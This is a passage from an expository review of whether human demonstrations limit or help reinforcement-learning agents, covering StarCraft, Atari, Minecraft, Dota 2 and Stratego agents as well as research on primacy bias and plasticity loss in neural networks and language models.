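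Liu nevertheless thinks that AlphaStar used too much human data. He argues that the reward for following z encouraged it to imitate people instead of exploring new tactics, and that the KL penalty made training stable but discouraged exploration. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*. They built a small version of AlphaStar that could train on ordinary commercial hardware, but it used human data in the same ways, so they did not test training without it. They described its final performance as "not ideal".

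AlphaStar's own ablation is evidence against this criticism, at least early in training. Removing the KL penalty and z made the agent much weaker, but it should have become stronger if exploration had been better without them. The criticism could still be right about later training, when an agent has mastered the human strategies and the penalty mainly keeps it from moving beyond them. Gradually reducing the penalty once the agent was strong would be a good test, but the ablation did not include this.

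Professional players found AlphaStar's play original. In DeepMind's announcement, Diego Schwimer called its strategies and style "entirely its own" and said that it made him question how many of StarCraft's possibilities professionals had explored. Grzegorz Komincz, one of the two professionals who lost to the 2018 version, also said that it had developed strategies different from those of human players. These quotations are not independent evidence, because DeepMind chose them for publicity and Schwimer had advised the team, but they make it hard to believe that the human prior confined AlphaStar to copying.

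### When more human data means more variety

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce AlphaStar at Tencent with less computing power. They trained an imitator on 309,571 games between Zerg players and then set up a league like AlphaStar's. The agents kept getting stronger, but within five days the league had very little strategic variety. z also had less and less influence on the main agent's behavior as RL went on.

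Scale was probably part of the problem. AlphaStar ran 192,000 games at once, while TStarBot-X ran 6,300. An exploiter that was reset to human-imitating weights needed a long time to catch up with the main agent, and a single training period as long as AlphaStar's would have taken TStarBot-X more than ten days. With shorter periods, the exploiters stayed too weak to be useful. Zerg-against-Zerg games also offer fewer opportunities for new strategies than a league with all three races.

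Han and colleagues restored variety by adding more human knowledge. They fine-tuned six copies of the imitator, each on a separate set of games featuring a particular unit or strategy, and started new exploiters from these copies. A KL penalty, stronger than the one applied to other agents, pulled each exploiter towards the copy it started from.

Han and colleagues wrote rules to guide their agent in a few critical situations. In StarCraft, units called Hydralisks are good against flying Mutalisks, but a player needs two particular buildings before making Hydralisks. People can learn this from the game's instructions and confirm it in a few matches. An RL agent may face the decision only once among the thousands of steps in a game, so it would need an enormous number of games to learn the connection. The rules pulled the policy towards the right response, which RL could then refine. Han and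 colleagues report that without these rules, agents trained with AlphaStar's objective failed to explore many critical strategies.

The resulting agent won 5–0 against a player from the Diamond league, and 5–0 and 4–1 against two players from the higher Master league, neither of whom specialised in Zerg. It was therefore well below AlphaStar's level. But its training weakens the argument that human data necessarily narrows what an agent explores, because RL narrowed its range of strategies and specialised human examples widened it again.

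TStarBot-X also used a weaker general constraint than AlphaStar. For most agents, the KL penalty for diverging from the imitator applied only during the first four minutes of a game. The penalty therefore kept pushing these agents to open as people do, but did not restrict how they played the rest of the game.

*AlphaDefect* (2026) reports that, in the card game Slay the Spire 2, practising from situations in human games made an agent's strategies more diverse without making the agent significantly stronger.

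### Later agents that used less human data

StarCraft Commander (SCC) suggests that AlphaStar used many more human games than necessary. Its developers, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), had 105,034 recorded games, about a ninth as many as DeepMind. They trained imitators on all of these games and on smaller samples. With the same training settings, an imitator trained on just 4,638 games reached about the same peak win rate against the Elite bot as one trained on all of them, slightly above 70%. The imitator trained on fewer games then got worse with further training, possibly because it was overfitting.

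The full dataset helped only when the researchers also increased the batch size, the number of examples the network learns from in each update. With a larger batch and further training on 3,458 strong players' wins, the win rate rose to 97%.

The quality of the players mattered too. Wang and colleagues compared two datasets of similar size, one of games by players rated above 4,300 and the other by players rated above 5,300. The imitator trained on the stronger players' games had a win rate about ten percentage points higher. Mathieu and colleagues later got weaker imitators when they selected better players, but the resulting datasets were also much smaller. The two results are compatible if better examples help only when there are enough of them.

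After imitation, SCC trained in a league similar to AlphaStar's. Its learner processed about 800 steps per second for each agent, compared with AlphaStar's 50,000. SCC then beat each of two top professionals 2–0. Although it had started from human play, players who faced it said it had discovered strategies that are rare in human games.

Four games are a small sample, and SCC played only Terran, in a setup similar to the one used for the less restricted 2018 version of AlphaStar. Wang and colleagues also started from human data, because they thought the range of human strategies was extremely difficult to explore from scratch. The experiment with 4,638 games tested only imitation, so it doesn't show that so few games would have been enough for RL. A small collection can teach an agent the basics but leave out many of the strategies that a KL penalty would need to preserve.

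Human games can also make exploration easier by reducing the number of choices. In *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, Liu, Pang and colleagues extracted *macro-actions*, ready-made sequences of actions, from experts' games, which made the set of possible actions about ten times smaller. An agent that chooses among these sequences can combine them in ways that no expert has tried, but it can't invent a new way of carrying out an individual step. Unlike a KL penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh, this limit remains unless the designers add more actions.

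A more recent approach replaces the StarCraft policy network with a program written by a language model. *Compiled Agency* (2026) has coding agents write Python programs that control the game through its raw interface, and tests the programs on 16 scenarios with unfamiliar maps and random seeds. Such agents don't have to discover through random play that armies need buildings and buildings need resources, because the text their language models learned from presumably explains this many times.

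## Other hard games, with and without human demonstrations

AlphaStar failed without human games, but OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, another long real-time strategy game, without using any. In both Atari games and Minecraft, some programs have needed human examples and others have succeeded without them, so whether a program needs them must depend on more than the game.

### A few human games on Atari

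Montezuma's Revenge, a game for the Atari 2600 console, is a standard test of exploration. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to earn the first points a player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump past an enemy and climb up to a key. DQN, an early program that combined RL with a deep neural network, explored by occasionally making random moves. After 200 million frames of this game, its score was still 0.

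Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, gave an improved version of DQN some human games to start from. One person played each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times, which produced between about 5,600 and 75,500 recorded steps per game. The resulting program, DQfD, estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s, and nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Before playing, it trained on the human games with a loss that included the term

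max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, h)

Here h is the human's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other action. The term reaches zero only when the human's action scores at least 0.8 more than any alternative, so the program starts out imitating the player. Other terms fit the estimates to the recorded rewards, so that RL can continue from those estimates. DQfD then played the games itself but kept training on the human games too.

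Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than a similar program without demonstrations on 41 of the 42 games. The other program took an average of 83 million steps to catch up. DQfD also beat the best human demonstration on 14 games, which pure imitation never did.

The lasting advantage was much narrower. Over 200 million steps, the program without demonstrations had a higher-scoring best stretch of play than DQfD in 22 of the 42 games. Many of the differences are small, but in Video Pinball it scored about 101,000 to DQfD's 19,000. A ceiling could produce a gap like that, since the human games kept pulling DQfD towards the player's choices. Road Runner is evidence against a general ceiling. RL programs usually exploit that game's scoring with play that looks very different from a human's. DQfD reached 50,200 points, close to the other program's 51,700, although its best human example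 scored 20,200.

Demonstrations made the most difference where rewards were rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD averaged 4,638 points, compared with 0.1 without demonstrations and 576 for pure imitation. That was far below the best human demonstration, which scored 34,900. In Private Eye, DQfD scored 42,457, compared with 154 without demonstrations. But pure imitation did just as well as DQfD, so RL seems to have added nothing there.

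### Minecraft from online videos

In Minecraft, players gather materials in a randomly generated world and craft them into tools. Diamonds lie deep underground, and mining them requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a stone pickaxe, a furnace and smelted iron. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, set their agent the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which usually takes proficient players more than 20 minutes.

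The agent used a mouse and keyboard, as people do, and acted 20 times per second. Cutting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even for a player already facing the tree. A policy that chose at random to attack half the time would cut a log in about one of every 10^18 attempts.

Online videos show what players saw but not which keys they pressed. The researchers therefore recorded about 2,000 hours of play by paid contractors, including their keypresses and mouse movements. They trained a network on these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it, then used the network to label 70,000 hours of online video. Training an imitation model on the labelled videos took about nine days on 720 GPUs.

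This model played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables per hour compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It never smelted iron, although people did so in its training videos. But it was a useful starting point for RL. In the RL stage, the agent earned rewards for 15 kinds of item that lead to a diamond pickaxe. Each run lasted about six days and covered 16.8 billion frames.

| Start of RL | Average reward | What the agent learned to get |
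|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost 0 | Occasional sticks, no reliable supply of logs |
| Imitation of all the videos | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| The same, then imitation of early-game videos | 25 | Diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| As in the row above, but without a KL penalty during RL | Stalled early | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

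People with the same goal got diamonds in 15% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 12%. Baker and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to luck.

The last row shows that, as in AlphaStar, good initial weights were not enough. Without the penalty, the agent only ever made the four items it could already make before RL. Baker and colleagues suggest that while RL was reinforcing early skills such as chopping wood, the network lost later ones that had not yet earned any reward. The penalty they used to prevent this was

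ρ × D(q‖p)

where q is the imitation model's policy and p is the learner's. With the divergence in this direction, the penalty grows quickly when the learner stops doing something that the imitation model sometimes does.

The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each round of training, reaching about 0.03 after about 4,000 rounds. The researchers had found that a high weight kept the agent from maximising its reward, while a low one failed to protect its skills. The human prior therefore both preserved skills and limited reward, and reducing the penalty over time was a way to get the first effect without the second.

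The model that played best before RL was a worse starting point than a weaker one. A model fine-tuned on recordings of contractors building houses made 213 times as many crafting tables as the original imitation model, while one fine-tuned on early-game videos made only 2.5 times as many. In a preliminary RL experiment, the house-building model led at first, but the early-game model overtook it after 800,000 episodes and was more likely to smelt iron. One possible reason is that the house-building recordings were narrower, so the model trained on them lost more of what it had learned from the original videos.

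### When the starting model already knows about the world

Baker and colleagues compared starting from imitation with starting from random weights. *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with a model that had already learned from human text and images. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model with about nine billion weights, on 16.4 hours of human play from 172 games, including Minecraft. The model then practised by RL in 16 simple games that the researchers had built for the purpose. The main test was Minecraft, which was not one of those 16 games. The table shows the results on 100 Minecraft tasks, with three attempts at each.

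| Training | Successes in 300 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53 | 17.67% |
| RL only | 50 | 16.67% |
| Imitation, then RL | 155 | 51.67% |

Imitation followed by RL worked about three times as well as either alone. General knowledge of the world evidently did not replace demonstrations here. Ouyang and colleagues say RL alone failed because the controls let the model hold down keys and combine several inputs at once. The demonstrations may have helped mainly by teaching the model how to operate a game rather than what to do in it.

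Their larger test, with 300 tasks, fits this explanation. RL after imitation raised the success rate from 12.5% to 52.3% on combat tasks, but only from 6.6% to 10.4% on tasks that involve gathering materials. The practice games had trained aiming and fighting, and no practice episode was longer than 50 turns. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about tasks that need long plans, such as finding diamonds.

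The demonstrations also included text by Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, which had written a goal for each recording and the reasoning behind each action. The experiment can't separate the benefit of this text from that of the human actions. RL alone might also have worked with more practice. The 51.67% result took only 25,600 practice episodes, compared with 1.4 million for Video PreTraining.

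### A learned model of the game

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first RL algorithm to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. It has three networks. A *world model* predicts what will happen after a given action, a *critic* estimates future reward, and an *actor* chooses what to do. The world model generates imagined sequences of about 15 steps for the actor to practise on, and the critic estimates the reward beyond them.

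DreamerV3's world model learns by predicting the game's images as well as its rewards, so it learns from every frame, even before the agent earns a reward. An algorithm that learns only from rewards has almost nothing to learn from until it finds some. In tests on 14 other tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that most of DreamerV3's performance depended on learning from the images.

The agent earned one point for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the first diamond. Each run lasted 100 million steps, equal to 58 days of continuous play, and took about nine days on one GPU. All ten runs found at least one diamond. Hafner and colleagues gave three other RL algorithms the same rewards and number of steps, but none of those algorithms found a diamond in any run.

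DreamerV3 was still unreliable. At the end of training, it found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes, which could last up to 30 minutes. The best Video PreTraining agent found them about 50 times as often, with a third of the time per episode.

The two projects also used different versions of the task. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action, while the Video PreTraining agent had to drag materials around a menu with the mouse. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks easier to break, because a policy that acts at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break one. The interface probably explains much of why Video PreTraining's randomly initialised agent could not reliably collect logs, even with 168 times as many frames as DreamerV3. It can't explain why DreamerV3 found diamonds and the other three algorithms did not, since all four used the same interface.

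### Returning to saved states

Go-Explore solves the exploration problem in Montezuma's Revenge by saving its progress. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue in *First return, then explore* that RL programs often lose track of promising situations, or fail to get back to them because they keep making random moves on the way. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It repeatedly picks one, restores the game to that exact state, takes up to 100 random actions from there and adds anything new to the archive. It treats two situations as the same if their screens match when shrunk to a coarse greyscale image.

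Suppose the first reward requires six stages, and random actions complete each stage once in 100 attempts. A program that starts over every time needs about 100^6, or a trillion, attempts. If it can save its progress after each stage, it needs about 6 × 100 = 600. The actual reduction is smaller because the archive also fills up with dead ends, but it can still make an otherwise infeasible search practical.

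The sequences of actions found this way work only if the game responds exactly as before. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, which trains a network to achieve the same results in a version of the game with random disturbances. This phase uses a method designed to learn from human demonstrations. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the algorithm, the only difference is that the demonstrations are produced automatically. The network still learns from examples, but they come from random exploration instead of a person.

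| Player or program | Score in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 |
| DQfD, with human demonstrations | 4,638 |
| Best human demonstration given to DQfD | 34,900 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore without restoring states, but with hand-chosen features | 97,728 |
| Human world record | 1.2 million |
| Go-Explore with hand-chosen features | 1,731,645 |

Go-Explore's score rose about 40-fold when it used hand-chosen features instead of the coarse image to tell places apart. These features were the character's room and position, the keys it held and the level it had reached.

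Go-Explore's exploration phase takes less computation than its second phase. Ecoffet and colleagues ran the exploration phase on 55 Atari games, but had enough computing power to run the second phase on only 11. In a separate experiment with a simulated robot arm, a more conventional exploration method ran for a billion frames without ever earning the reward for putting an object on the right shelf. Go-Explore's exploration phase needed only a fiftieth as many frames.

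Restoring a saved state is possible only in a simulator. The version that scored 97,728 instead trains a policy to return to places in the archive, so the approach does not depend entirely on saved states. However, this version has to spend time on every return.

### Shaped rewards and a very large budget

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. The AI system OpenAI Five played it in roughly 20,000 steps, choosing among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at each step. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system started training from random weights and played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against earlier ones.

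The researchers made the task easier in several ways. They gave OpenAI Five rewards and penalties for events during the game, such as collecting resources or losing a hero, as well as for the final result. They chose these rewards at the start of the project, based on their experience of the game, and considered them important for successful training. The program bought items according to hand-written rules and played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

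OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, and used 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. It then beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. Over four days of public play, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human teams abandoned, but OpenAI Five won 99.0% of the rest.

Part of the compute went on changes to the game and the program during training. A second run, which used the final design from the start, needed only 150 petaflop/s-days and produced a program that won more than 98% of its games against the first version. The compute needed therefore depended heavily on what the designers had already learned.

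Even with this much practice, exploration sometimes failed. When OpenAI's team replaced a hand-written rule with an action the policy could choose, the policy sometimes quickly learned never to use it, because the action helped only in rare circumstances. AlphaStar's designers had described the same problem with air units and used human data to counter it, while OpenAI's team kept some of the hand-written rules.

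As OpenAI Five improved, its play became more like human play, although it was not trained on human games. For example, it learned to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes. It still differed from human players in some ways, such as moving heroes around the map more often and attacking with badly injured ones. Berner and colleagues caution that the shaped rewards probably influenced its style.

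### A learning rule for hidden information

DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A game often takes hundreds of moves, and the two players' starting arrangements can combine in about 10^66 ways. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained DeepNash from scratch by self-play. It used neither search nor shaped rewards.

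In games with hidden information, ordinary self-play can cycle between policies. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player favours heads, the second learns to show tails, so the first switches to tails, and so on. Neither settles on the best policy, which is to choose at random. When both players do this, they are at a *Nash equilibrium*, because neither can do better by changing only their own policy.

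DeepNash's learning rule damps these cycles by changing the reward to

r − η × ln(p(a)/q(a)) + η × ln(p′(b)/q′(b))

Here r is the ordinary reward, a is the learner's move, p is its policy and q is a reference policy. On average, the middle term subtracts η times the KL divergence between the learner's policy and the reference, as a KL penalty would. The last term is the counterpart for the opponent's move b, which keeps the game zero-sum. Once training settles, the resulting policy becomes the new reference and the process starts again. In simple two-player games, this sequence provably converges to a Nash equilibrium.

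AlphaStar's KL penalty used a fixed reference policy derived from human data. DeepNash's penalty uses its own earlier policy, which is updated during training, so it stabilises learning without tying the program to its starting point. The comparison suggests that human data helped AlphaStar partly by keeping self-play stable. Perolat and colleagues list expert data among the tricks others had used to do this.

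DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego games against strong human players on Gravon, an online games site, and placed third in the site's rankings. It also won more than 97% of its games against existing Stratego programs. Its play was expert rather than superhuman, but DeepNash shows that a program can learn a long game without human examples, search or intermediate rewards. This was probably possible partly because nearly every legal move in Stratego changes the position and games between random players sometimes end in a win, whereas random play in StarCraft rarely accomplishes anything.

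### Are shaped rewards human knowledge?

The table compares these cases. The Atari row for DQfD gives the average length of the human demonstrations.

| Program and task | Length of one attempt | Rewards | Human data or its substitute | Strength reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQfD, Montezuma's Revenge | About 3,600 steps | Game score, very sparse | Five human games | About the average human score |
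| Video PreTraining, Minecraft | 12,000 steps | 15 kinds of item | 70,000 hours of video | Diamonds in almost 20% of episodes |
| Player-1, Minecraft | Up to 1,000 steps | Frequent, in practice games only | 16.4 hours of human play and a pretrained model | 38% of 300 short tasks |
| DreamerV3, Minecraft | Up to 36,000 steps | 12 milestones | Learned world model | Diamonds in 0.4% of episodes |
| Go-Explore, Montezuma's Revenge | Up to 400,000 frames | Game score, very sparse | Saved states | Above the best demonstration given to DQfD |
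| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | About 20,000 steps | Frequent, hand-shaped | Shaped rewards, written rules and a very large budget | Beat the world champions |
| DeepNash, Stratego | Often hundreds of moves | Result of the game | Learning rule that damps cycles | Third on Gravon |

Several of these substitutes came from people who knew the game. Marcus raised a similar objection about AlphaGo Zero's built-in structure, and it applies more strongly here. Someone who had never played Minecraft would not know that a furnace is a step towards a diamond, but a program that earns a point for making a furnace does not have to learn this.

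Rewarding an agent for each milestone helps in much the same way as saved states. The agent can master one stage before it has to attempt the next, so the expected number of attempts grows with the sum of the stages' difficulties instead of their product. But milestones help only if the agent can reach the first one. Video PreTraining's randomly initialised agent could earn rewards for 15 kinds of item, but it earned almost no reward.

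Milestones contain much less human knowledge than demonstrations. Hafner and colleagues' list has 12 items and doesn't explain how to find iron or escape from an enemy. Most of the list follows from the game's rules, because players need an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. OpenAI Five's rewards involved more human judgement, because collecting resources usually helps a team win Dota 2 but no rule guarantees that it will.

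A milestone, unlike a demonstration, doesn't make any action less likely, which is important for the ceiling claim. An agent can reach a milestone by a method no person has ever used and still get the full reward, whereas an imitator starts out with a low probability of using unusual methods. Shaped rewards can still limit an agent by making it pursue the wrong thing. In Baker and colleagues' reward system, for example, the fastest way to earn the reward for cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent then has no table for making its next tool.

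Written rules are more restrictive than either. OpenAI Five could not discover a better way to buy items, however long it trained, because written rules made that decision. Berner and colleagues believe that it could have become stronger with fewer rules. A program can thus train without any human games and still be limited by rules that people wrote.

### The same game with a different algorithm or budget

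Whether a program needs demonstrations depends on the algorithm as well as the game, as results within a single game show most clearly. Without demonstrations, DQN scored no points in Montezuma's Revenge, while Go-Explore scored more than the best demonstration given to DQfD. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 found diamonds, while three other algorithms failed with the same rewards, controls and number of steps. Someone who had tried only those three might have concluded that the task required human data.

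The value of human demonstrations also depends on how long the agent trains. After a million steps, DQfD's demonstrations looked essential on nearly all of the 42 Atari games, but after 200 million they made a large difference on only a few. AlphaStar's failure without human games was likewise observed with only one algorithm and one amount of training, and nobody has tested whether the substitutes for human data that worked elsewhere would have been enough for StarCraft.

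A program may also have to learn without any trial and error in the real game. Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, returned to human data for this reason. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey with later updates, Dreamer 4's world model learned from 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft. The policy started from imitation and then improved by RL entirely inside the world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds without any practice in the real game. It could simulate sequences of actions that no player had tried, but it predicted their consequences using a model learned from recordings of human play.

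## How early training can make a network harder to improve

The simplest RL algorithms keep a separate number for each action in each situation. New experience can always overwrite these numbers, so a bad start does no lasting harm. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training on human games can affect how well it learns from later games, even if the human games were excellent.

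Four problems can arise when a network goes through one phase of training and then another.

| Problem | What happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy bias | The network overfits its earliest experience and learns little from what comes later | Give the failed agent's data to a fresh network |
| Loss of plasticity | After long training, the network learns new tasks less well | Train a copy on a new task and compare it with a fresh or less trained network |
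| Loss of the prior | RL overwrites useful skills before the agent gets to use them | Test those skills directly during RL |
| Entropy collapse | The policy becomes so certain that it stops trying alternatives | Measure the entropy of its choices |

Loss of the prior does not support the claim that human data puts a ceiling on performance, because the program then does worse by keeping too little of what it learned from people. The other three problems could support the claim if human data causes them.

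### Overfitting the first experiences

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. Their algorithm stores the agent's experience in a replay buffer and keeps training on samples from it, normally updating the network once per step. In a test called heavy priming, the agent collected 100 steps of experience, and they updated the network 100,000 times on those steps before returning to normal training. After almost a million new steps, the agent had still not recovered.

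A badly trained network can fail to learn even when the agent has collected good enough data, as another experiment showed with a milder form of the problem. An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. The researchers then started again with random weights but put the failed agent's experience in the buffer, and the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance.

The paper's remedy is to reset the last few layers of the network to random weights from time to time while keeping the replay buffer. For one algorithm, tested on 26 Atari games, resets raised the combined score from 0.380 to 0.478. For two others, tested on simulated robots, they raised it from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates for each step of data, and with 32 updates per step they more than doubled one algorithm's score. Emptying the buffer as well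 was very harmful, because the agent then had no data to relearn from.

Like most of the evidence on primacy bias, these experiments concern an agent's own early experience, and none of them used human data. The 971,000 games that AlphaStar imitated are also much harder to overfit than a hundred steps by an untrained robot, because they form a larger and more varied collection. A day of self-play made AlphaGo's imitation network much stronger, so it clearly could still improve.

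The risk of primacy bias should be greater when a program trains many times on a few demonstrations. This may have happened to DQfD, since a program without demonstrations eventually did better in about half of the Atari games. But DQfD never stopped imitating the human player, so we can't tell from its results whether primacy bias played any part.

If primacy bias does affect programs that start from human games, resetting the network could remove the games' effect on its weights without discarding the games. They would stay in the buffer, and the reset network would learn from them again, together with newer and better play.

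### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Earlier training can hurt a network's later performance even when the earlier data is as good as the later data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an image classifier on a random half of a dataset and then on the whole dataset. They trained a second classifier of the same design on the whole dataset from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the first classified 51.7% of new images correctly and the second 56.2%.

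Both halves of the data came from the same collection, so the first half was not misleading. Even a few passes over it caused some damage. Logistic regression, a simple model without hidden layers, was hardly affected. Ash and Adams found settings that closed the gap for the larger network, but training then took about as long as it did from random weights. The final weights also had little correlation with the starting weights, so the network had in effect lost what it learned from the first half.

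Their own remedy, *shrink and perturb*, changes every weight before the new phase of training:

new weight = λ × old weight + a little random noise

Shrinking the weights of a simple L-layer network to λ times their size multiplies its final scores by λ^L. With λ = 0.6 and three layers, the factor is 0.216, which has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to about 4.6. The top-ranked option stays the same, but its probability is much lower. When Ash and Adams supplied images in batches of 1,000, a network treated this way with λ = 0.6 was as accurate as one retrained from scratch each time, and it trained much faster.

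They also pretrained networks on one set of images and then trained them on part of another. Pretraining often helped when the second set was small, but a random start frequently did better once that set was large enough. If the ceiling claim is right, the same should happen to a program that starts from human games and then generates plenty of its own. The analogy is imperfect because the harm appeared only on images the classifier had not trained on, and a self-play program constantly produces new positions, so it has less opportunity to memorise a fixed set.

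In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in sequence. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder over time. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear model, or worse.

The same paper shows that RL can ruin a network even when the task stays the same. An agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, learned to make a simulated ant-like robot walk. Its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. The agent started from random weights and never saw a human example, so a random start does not protect against loss of plasticity.

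Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside the networks that may explain the loss.

- Dead units. A unit that almost always outputs zero contributes nothing. In many networks its incoming weights then get almost no updates, so it rarely recovers.
- Growing weights. As the weights grow, an update of a given size changes the network relatively less.
- Falling feature rank. The units come to respond in similar ways, which leaves fewer distinct features for a new task to use.

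Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps restarting a few of the least useful units. It measures a unit's usefulness by a running average of

|output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

A restarted unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does. The algorithm also protects it from another restart until it has had time to learn something. In a layer of 512 units, the algorithm restarted about one unit every 200 updates.

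Dohare and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that learned 100 categories of image, five at a time. The method eliminated a deficit that had left the classifier 5% less accurate than a network retrained from scratch. With both the method and a small penalty on large weights, the walking robot kept improving throughout its 50 million steps. A penalty without the restarts helped less, because the weights became so small that the robot could not settle on good behaviour.

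*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of this work, suggests that primacy bias may result from lost plasticity. The two still have different implications for human data. Using more examples easily prevents overfitting to a few early ones, but training for a long time on any data can cause loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues also note that plasticity loss may not occur after a small number of tasks. Moving from imitation to RL is only one change, although RL then brings many more because the agent's behaviour and its opponents keep changing.

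### Plasticity in language models

Language models start from far more human data than any game-playing program, because they first learn to predict trillions of *tokens* (words or parts of words) of mostly human text. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether this much training makes a model worse at learning. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, using five billion tokens of each. After each round of eight, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its predictions improved.

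At first, more training on the other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually it made every one of them worse at it, later in larger models than in smaller ones. The number of five-billion-token blocks before the decline roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. The formula puts it at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. Both figures are extrapolations well beyond the largest model tested. They also mark the point where learning starts to get worse, not where it stops, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small.

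The decline did not depend on abrupt switches between languages, because three of the smaller models also got worse at learning Vietnamese when they trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages. None of the suspected causes explained the results consistently. The model with 12 million weights kept losing plasticity without gaining inactive units, and the one with 106 million kept losing it while its average weight was shrinking.

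Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, had already found a similar problem in a larger model. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, a model with one billion weights, from different stages of its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After both had learned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token copy was up to 3% worse at following them and about 2% worse on some general tests. Versions with seven billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

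In this case, overtrained models are harder to improve because they are fragile. When Springer and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, those with more pretraining lost more of their ability. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Smaller updates preserve more of the model's existing abilities but limit what it can learn. This would be a drawback of human data in later training, but Springer and colleagues did not test whether RL has the same effect, leaving that to future work.

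One remedy is stronger weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during pretraining. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2026) reports that this can make a model better at learning later, even though the model predicts its pretraining text less well.

The decline seems to depend on how long a model has trained, so a model trained equally long on machine-generated text would presumably decline too. This evidence therefore doesn't show that human text causes the problem.

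### When RL destroys what imitation taught

Many RL algorithms, like DreamerV3, train an actor and a critic together, and the actor shifts towards whatever the critic rates highly. Human demonstrations can teach the actor what to do, but if the critic still has random weights when RL begins, its ratings are meaningless.

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) observed this damage in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*. People used virtual reality to record 100 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm stacking blocks. An actor trained on these demonstrations lost its pretrained weights in the first epoch of RL. The table shows the best success rate each method reached when only a complete stack earned a reward.

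| Training | Two blocks | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|
| RL only | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation only | 65% | 1% |
| Imitation, then RL | 65% | 1% |
| RL with a continuing imitation loss | 99% | 99% |

To exceed the 65% in the first three rows, the agent needed to keep more of what it had learned, so imitation had not imposed a ceiling at that level. Training the critic beforehand on stored experience did not help, because that experience did not come from the current actor.

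The method in the last row kept the demonstrations available throughout RL and added a loss for departing from them. For a human action h, the loss was

(actor's action − h)², counted only if Q(s, h) > Q(s, actor's action)

Here Q is the critic's estimate, and once it is higher for the actor's choice than for the human's, the imitation loss for that situation disappears. Human data can therefore protect the policy early in training without limiting it later. This filter made learning faster with three blocks but had mixed effects with taller stacks. The imitation loss itself mattered more, since without it the arm took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks and never managed four or more.

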